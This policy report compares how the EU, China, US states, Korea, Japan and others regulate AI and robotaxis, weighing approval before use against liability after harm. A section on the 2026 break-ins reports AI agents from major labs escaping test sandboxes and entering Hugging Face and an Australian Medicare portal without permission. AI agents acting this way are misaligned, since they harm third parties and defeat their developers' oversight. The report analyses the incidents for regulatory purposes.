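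None of this work concerns AI, and countries with strong constraints tend to be rich and democratic, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the constraints. The results probably apply better to data centres, which, like power stations, cannot be moved, than to subscription software. Stable politics may therefore matter a good deal for where companies build computing capacity and much less for how quickly a business such as an insurer starts using AI.

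### Errors caught and interests protected

Defenders of vetoes also argue that they prevent mistakes. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 text within a few months, its AI law would have had no specific rules for the models that mattered most two years later. Colorado legislated early and rewrote its act before it took effect. But a late law is harder to enforce because companies have already built their products without it in mind, and it does little for people harmed in the meantime.

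Critics argue that vetoes favour whoever benefits from the existing rule. Suppose a lobby has a 30 per cent chance of winning over any one player. If one player decides, the lobby blocks a change 30 per cent of the time. If three must agree, the lobby needs to win over only one of them, and if it can try each separately, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the term "vetocracy" for a system in which this has gone too far.

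Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for this effect in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), which followed 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. Some technologies, like the car, replaced something an established industry already sold, while others had no close predecessor. Institutions that affected how easily lobbies could obtain protection mattered much more for the spread of technologies with a predecessor, which suggests that old industries used politics to hold back new ones.

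AI developers, as well as established professions, can benefit when no new law passes. Taxi drivers and doctors may lobby to keep licensing rules that exclude machines, and AI developers, some of which are among the richest companies in the world, can lobby just as effectively to prevent rules where none exist. A developer that opposes a federal safety bill needs only one chamber of Congress or the president on its side to block it.

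Lawmakers can shift this advantage by deciding what happens if their successors fail to agree. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have ended its pre-emption of state laws after three years unless Congress voted to extend it. Companies that wanted to keep the pre-emption would then have had to win over every veto player again.

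## Approval before use or liability after harm

Where lawmakers have not regulated a technology, a company can release an AI product without permission, but it can be sued afterwards, for example by a patient who was given the wrong drug or by a state whose residents the company misled. This is liability after harm, which discourages carelessness by making companies pay for the harm it causes. Under approval before use, the company has to test its product, file documents or obtain a licence before selling it. Most countries use both methods. A drug maker needs permission to sell a new medicine, and patients can still sue if it injures them. Countries differ in which method they rely on for a given danger and in how strictly they enforce it.

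### What courts and regulators need

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when a company knows more about its product than officials do, because the company can weigh the cost of each precaution against the damages it would avoid, and nobody has to write a rule for every case. Courts also cost relatively little, since they deal only with products that someone blames for an injury. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the right company and can collect what the court awards.

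Requiring approval before use lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. The regulator needs to know which dangers to look for, employ people who can find them, and have the power to refuse approval. The requirement also delays every product, including those that would never have hurt anybody.

Suppose an AI system that reads hospital scans would give patients 3 units of benefit a month, and one such system in twenty has a flaw that would do 400 units of harm before doctors noticed. If a six-month examination always finds the flaw, patients lose 18 units of benefit while they wait but avoid 20 units of harm on average, so the examination is slightly better than none. If examiners catch only half the flaws, patients avoid only 10 units of harm on average and would be better off without the examination.

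The best-known case for approval comes from medicine. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. However, American law hardly regulated drug trials, and the company had already given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for testing. Some American children were born with the same defects. Congress tightened the rules on trials later in 1962.

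### When the damage is larger than the company

Suppose a developer with assets of $20 billion has built a system with a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, say by disabling hospital computers across a country. Further tests would cost $0.5 billion and halve that chance. They would cut the expected damage from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the public would gain twice what the tests cost. But even if the developer is liable for all the damage, it can't lose more than its $20 billion. The tests would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.2 billion, from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion, so it skips them.

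The incentive is weaker still if victims cannot always prove where the damage came from.

| Developer's assets | What the tests save it if victims always win | What the tests save it if victims win half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

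If victims always win in court, the tests save a developer more than they cost only if it has assets of more than $50 billion. If victims win half the time, the tests never save more than they cost, however rich the developer is. Courts could make up for the lost cases by doubling the damages in the others, but only a developer able to pay $200 billion would face the full effect, because raising an award beyond what a company can pay gives it no further reason to test.

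This could also be a problem for rich AI developers, because much of a technology company's value depends on the future sales investors expect, and investors would lower their expectations when the claims arrived.

Liability is hard to prove even when the losses are small. If an insurer's system wrongly rejects one claim in two hundred, each affected customer loses a modest amount and cannot see the pattern. If a criminal uses a freely downloadable model to write malicious software, the victims have to find the criminal, identify the model, and then persuade a court that its developer should have prevented the misuse.

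Compulsory insurance can help when a harm is too large for the developer to pay for. If the developer in the example had to insure the full $100 billion, running the tests would cut a fair premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, and testing would again be worth its cost. American law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957 and to share the cost of a large accident since 1975, although it also caps what they owe. An AI insurer would have to check that the tests took place and price the risk of a disaster that has never happened, so it would need much of the expertise that a regulator needs.

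A government can also fine a developer for skipping the tests, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $0.3 billion, even if inspectors caught every omission.

### Europe's risk classes

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness, grade exams or help the police, and AI that controls the safety of products such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and complete a "conformity assessment" before they sell them. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and makers of synthetic images must mark them as synthetic. The Act adds no new duties for providers of most other software.

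For most of the listed uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, checking its system against the requirements and signing a declaration instead of applying for a licence. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed an outside check under older law. An employer in Lyon who buys software to rank applicants would therefore rely mainly on the vendor's declaration, backed by fines if the vendor lied. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet.

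General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products, don't need permission either. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, developers agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

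The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU therefore supervises the most capable models after release and can withdraw them, but it doesn't require approval before release.

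The EU is also updating its liability rules. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a revised product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and it can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules reduce the attribution problem for physical injury, psychological harm and damaged property. The directive does not cover the losses of someone denied a job or a loan by a biased system.

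Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading developers' models under voluntary agreements, often before release, but it has no legal power to stop a company from releasing one.

### What China tests for

For public chatbots, China comes closest to approval before use. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing is formally a notification, but in practice officials review the company's test results and can try out the model, and the company needs to appear on the register before it opens the service.

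*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the tests and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard in force since November 2025 builds on the 2024 document.

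A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. There is no pass mark for whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether it stays within its operator's instructions.

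The regulator enforces these rules. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and in June 2025 it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first months of a campaign against misuse. But a company that only tests a model internally does not have to file anything.

*From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation* (Tonev, 2024) found that China had adopted more binding AI rules than the United States, and linked the difference to China's "state-permeated" capitalism and the United States' "liberal" capitalism. The link is plausible, but a count of binding rules is a weak measure of safety. China's tests are strict about what a chatbot tells the public, the Party's main concern, but much looser about the dangers that worry researchers who study the most capable models.

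### The United States: agencies, states and courts

American federal agencies regulate AI by sector, under laws that mostly predate it. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which rarely requires a new clinical trial. No agency licenses general-purpose models, and a chatbot that gives medical advice can avoid FDA review if its maker does not offer it as a medical device.

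California's SB 53, the first of the state laws on the most capable models, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report on a model before deploying it. Neither document needs state approval. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

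The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of roughly fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no specific safety standards and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Late changes weakened it further. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. They also replaced public disclosure of the risks from models that companies use internally with confidential summaries for the state.

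For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's is $1 million for each violation, or 0.005 per cent of those sales. By the earlier example's arithmetic, a fine that small would not give anyone enough reason to spend half a billion dollars on tests. Publicity, and the lawsuits that might follow a false statement, probably matter more to developers than the fine.

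Defenders of California's AI law think its limited scope is an advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed the principle behind it, "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench useless practices while late ones leave the public exposed. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that not requiring approval before deployment leaves room for experiment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

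SB 53 is weakest on what happens after an incident is reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have, since reports go to an emergency office and the public may never see them. The office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law.

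States can sue even where there is no rule to enforce. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, deceptive practices, public nuisance and other claims, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). By November at least eight states had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

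These cases are well suited to liability because the victims are identifiable, everyone knows which company made the product, and the company can pay. The states still have to persuade a court that a conversation caused an injury. If they succeed, every chatbot maker will learn from the damages what carelessness costs. But the verdicts will come years after the conversations, and by then the companies will have replaced the models several times.

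### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it singles out sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Companies that provide these systems must manage the risks, be able to explain results and have people oversee the systems. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce the models' risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

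The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a large company could easily pay, and the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The science ministry's power to investigate companies and order them to fix or stop violations is a more serious threat, because a company would lose more by damaging its reputation with regulators than by paying the fine.

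Japan's AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate when AI violates people's rights, then give guidance. Older laws on copyright, privacy and defamation still apply, with their own penalties.

Such a law depends on companies caring what the ministry thinks. Japanese officials long steered steel and car makers by advice, but those firms also depended on the ministry for foreign currency and loans, which American AI developers do not. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office pressed X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images of real people that its chatbot Grok had produced. X was already restricting the tool under pressure from several other governments, so it is hard to tell what Japan could have achieved alone.

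### Permission in stages

A government can also begin with approval and relax it as evidence builds up. In October 2026 Utah let a company called Nolla Health use an AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before anyone takes the drug. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

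The scheme concentrates doctors' time where the uncertainty is greatest, but it can miss rare mistakes. Suppose each patient gets one prescription. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 3 per cent of prescriptions, the chance of at least one among the first 100 patients is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is only 10 per cent for the first 100 patients and 39 per cent for the first 500. The rarer mistake would therefore probably first appear after the close checks had ended.

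Approving AI in stages is sensible for prescribing acne cream, because even a bad mistake will usually hurt one person, who can complain and sue. Staged approval suits harms that are frequent or small, but it offers little protection against a failure that happens once in ten thousand uses and disables a hospital network. The permission it grants can also stay narrow. Utah's pilot covered only one company's acne prescriptions, and the state would need new trials before an AI prescribed heart drugs.

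### Who learned of the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. These incidents were the first large test of the rules for the most capable models.

In the best-known case, the public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days later and disclosed this on 21 July. California's new law did not apply because it excludes incidents during the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official told a hearing in August that the episode "did not meet the threshold"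 for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard about it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

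Outsiders depend largely on developers for information about incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents. OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack. They could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. OpenAI deserves some credit, since the law did not require it to publish anything or give outside researchers access. But a company that chooses what investigators may see will probably not give them the evidence most useful to a court.

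State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the means to shut it down, pay for yearly outside audits, and report incidents within 72 hours. It defined an incident by the increased risk of serious harm, so the reporting rule could apply before anyone was hurt. Wiener's view is therefore plausible for reporting, but it is much less certain that the audits would have prevented the attack. Critics thought the shutdown rule was technically infeasible and a threat to models that anyone can download. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and one of them, Ro Khanna, argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

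### What followed

California had the fastest visible response, mostly without using its AI law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. In August a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to be more open about the attack (City & State PA, 2026), and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). A software trade group objected that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor.

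Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). By mid-November the state was publishing its next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the attack was disclosed. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Relying on older law, the state claims that OpenAI's promises about safety deceived the public and that its practices are a public nuisance because they endanger people. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI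 lab has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

The nuisance claim avoids part of the weakness in the worked example, because a state can ask a court to stop a danger while the company is still solvent, whereas ordinary victims have to wait for damage. If Bonta wins, a judge will be setting safety practices for an AI developer with help from expert witnesses but no testing laboratory. The order would bind OpenAI but not its competitors, which would have to be sued separately.

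The Commission has stronger powers but has moved more slowly. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

| Place | Strongest tool in the text | Use of it by early December 2026 |
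|---|---|---|
| European Union | Fines of 3 per cent of sales, or withdrawal of a model | Requests for information, with formal investigations in preparation |
| China | No public launch without assessment and filing | Routine use against chatbots and other public services |
| California | Penalties of $1 million per violation of SB 53 | A lawsuit over the break-ins, under older laws |
| New York | Penalties of up to $3 million | None, since the law starts in January 2027 |
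| South Korea | Orders to stop a violation, and fines of up to 30 million won | No fines during the first year, as the government promised |
| Japan | Investigation and guidance | Requests to companies |

China is the only place in the table where officials routinely use their strongest tool, mostly to control content. The EU has the most severe penalties for developers of general-purpose models but has been able to impose them for only four months. California was the first to get a case into court because its attorney general could bring it under existing law.

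The Commission may also lack power over the conduct in question, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers disputed the Act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). California's incident rules and China's filing system also leave out internal tests. American drug law had a similar gap before 1962, when a company could not sell thalidomide but could hand it out for trials. Congress closed the gap by requiring companies to satisfy the FDA before testing a drug on people. The equivalent for AI would be rules on how developers must contain a model while they test what it can do.

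## Robotaxis under different national rules

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, allow a closer comparison between countries than most AI products do because most governments require some permission before a driverless car can carry the public. California requires a permit even to test a driverless car on its roads, whereas an AI developer needs none to test a new model in its own offices. Companies and regulators also count the cars and rides, and in some places they publish crash records.

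### Who has to agree

In the United States, the federal government sets standards for how carmakers build cars, and the states decide who or what may drive them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve driving software before use. A company that removes the steering wheel may need an exemption from older standards, but one that adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary car does not.

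In California, a robotaxi company needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, got its permit to test without a driver in October 2018, but the commission did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. City officials objected that stalled cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but the city had no vote on the commission's decision.

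In 2018, Arizona's governor issued an executive order allowing cars to drive with nobody inside, as long as the company certified that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely after a fault. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Texas had gone further in 2017 with a law that required no permit and barred cities from making their own rules. Since 2026, companies in Texas have needed a state authorisation, but its requirements are still much lighter than California's.

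In China, city governments issue robotaxi permits within a framework set by national ministries. A company first tests on public roads, then carries passengers, then charges them, and then removes the safety driver, and it repeats much of this in each city. Wuhan let the search company Baidu run paid rides with nobody at the wheel in August 2022, two months after California allowed Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to do so at night in part of San Francisco. In October 2026 the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this as a last major test before commercial approval.

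Germany, Britain and Japan passed national laws. Germany's law, in force since July 2021, allows driverless vehicles in regular service. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the area where it will run, and a human technical supervisor must be able to switch it off remotely. Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. The transport ministry approves the vehicle, and a prefecture's public safety commission permits the service after consulting the local mayor.

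Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and makes a company, instead of the person in the car, responsible for how it drives. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027 and brought forward a permit scheme for taxi pilots to spring 2026. A pilot also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

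| Place | Who must agree to a driverless taxi service | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Two state agencies | Paid service in several cities |
| Arizona | The state, on the company's certification | Paid service in Phoenix |
| Texas | The state, since 2026 | Paid service in four cities |
| China | Each city, within national rules | Paid service in several cities |
| Germany | A federal agency and the state concerned | Tests, with Waymo planning to enter |
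| Britain | The national government and the local licensing authority | Road tests in London and Manchester |
| Japan | The transport ministry and the prefecture's public safety commission | Small fixed-route services, with Waymo planning to enter |

### Cars, cities and rides in 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). It operated in 15 American metropolitan areas, up from 13 at the start of September. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) lists ten more countries it plans to enter, including Germany, Japan and England.

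Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg has estimated it. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German blog post, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, more than 300 in Austin, about 100 in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and some dozens in San Antonio. California has more than half of the company's cars, although its permits are slower than those of Arizona and Texas. Texas, which had the lightest rules of the three states for most of the past decade, has about as many cars as Phoenix.

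The San Francisco Bay Area has about 180 Waymo cars per million residents, Austin 120, Phoenix 100 and Los Angeles 70. The highest and lowest figures are both in California, where the same two agencies regulate the cars. State rules may have affected when Waymo started, but they do not explain where its cars are now.

The best figures also come from California, because the state makes companies report their trips. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses these reports to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles.

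Baidu runs China's largest fleet, Apollo Go, but publishes less about it. In a stock exchange filing, Baidu reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak above 300,000 in a week. Its results for the third quarter of 2026, which 杨 (2026) summarises in *百度Q3财报*, give the distance driven and the number of cities, 30, but not the total number of rides. The 30 include London and Hong Kong's airport island, where Apollo Go is only testing. Baidu also announced that driverless rides in Shenzhen had risen by about 170 per cent in a quarter. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that because Baidu does not disclose the size of its Shenzhen fleet, outsiders cannot tell whether each car became busier or Baidu added cars.

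Baidu's rivals disclose more about their fleets. Pony AI's quarterly filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports that the company had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) reports that WeRide's fleet had passed 1,800 by the end of July. Including Baidu's cars, China's total fleet is probably similar in size to that of the United States, although nobody can check this closely.

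Germany, Britain and Japan are far behind. In September 2026 Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb, Croatia, with nobody at the wheel, and called it the first trial of its kind in Europe. If that is right, Germany had gone more than five years under its self-driving law without such a trial. Volkswagen has tested self-driving vans in Hamburg with a safety driver on board. Japan's first driverless service under its 2023 law, at Eiheiji, used electric carts that ran at 12 kilometres an hour along about two kilometres of a former railway line.

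### What the crash figures can show

The most detailed published evidence concerns Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) counted every crash that Waymo's cars had with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared the rate per mile with that of human drivers on similar streets in the same counties, estimated from police crash records and traffic counts. They adjusted the human figures upwards because drivers do not report every injury to the police, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most because a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in the suburbs.

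Waymo's cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 85 per cent fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. Because serious crashes were rare, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent.

Kusano and most of the co-authors worked for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company has to file with the government, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. Insurance claims also support the result. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. It had 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the age of ordinary Americans' cars explains little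 of the difference.

Injury figures make robotaxis look like slightly better drivers than they are, because a robotaxi driving to its next customer has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. If the people injured in a two-car crash were equally likely to be in either car, and the robotaxi were empty for half its miles, a quarter fewer people would be injured even if the software drove exactly like a person. That is a real safety gain, but it doesn't come from better driving, and it is much smaller than the four-fifths reduction in the study.

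The average human is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles and have 60 per cent of crashes. Their crash rate per mile is then about 67 per cent of the rate for all drivers. A robotaxi at 70 per cent would beat the average but fail the British test of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's published rates would pass both tests in this example.

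Showing that a robotaxi fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers is harder, because deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive to show this. If human drivers cause *r* deaths a mile, a fleet that is no safer has a chance of e^(−*rm*) of driving *m* miles without one. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rm* reaches 3. At the recent American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death. Any death, even one caused by another car, raises the distance required.

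China's robotaxis have driven long distances, but China lacks published evidence of their safety. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said at the APEC summit in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The claim comes without a list of crashes or a description of the human drivers in the comparison. Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) with nobody at the wheel by mid-2026, so Baidu could produce a study as large as Waymo's.

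Insurance prices offer partial evidence of safety. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 per cent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 per cent in 2025. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so its price is better evidence than a chief executive's claims. But a large customer can also negotiate a discount, and being safer than taxi drivers who work long shifts is a low standard.

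Raw crash counts can also make robotaxis look less safe than they are. Tesla reported 14 incidents in about eight months in Austin while its small fleet still carried human safety monitors, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That looks poor for so few cars, but companies must report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, and calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven.

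### What companies must report

These gaps follow from what governments ask companies to disclose. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports. It can then open an investigation and press for a recall. In May 2026 such reports led it to investigate Avride, whose cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and hit objects in the road (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). California also requires its own collision reports and the trip data used in Hubbard's figures.

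Chinese rules for road tests require a company to tell the local authorities within 24 hours of a crash that kills or seriously injures somebody. The authorities don't have to publish these reports or any other information, and they generally don't. Germany requires the owner of a driverless vehicle to store data such as its position, speed and interventions by the technical supervisor, and the federal authority can pass some of this to researchers. Britain's Act provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The German and British arrangements look sensible, but neither has yet been applied to a public fleet.

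### After something goes wrong

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

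Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days and recalled the software in 950 cars. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept its permits throughout, and in March 2024 the same state commission let it expand to Los Angeles.

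In China's most important case, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated highways. Wuhan police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and reported no injuries. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese news article written a hundred days later, says that there were several rear-end collisions and that one passenger waited nearly two hours on an elevated road. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which made each one stop where it was.

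The authorities halted the whole Wuhan service the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that within a month they had also stopped issuing new permits nationwide, so no company could add cars, start a test or enter another city. Services that already had permits elsewhere kept running. Cities began issuing permits again in July, after an industry-wide review, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In Wuhan, some residents managed to order rides in the suburbs in August, but in November local officials still said Baidu's cars were in road tests before a phased return to paid service.

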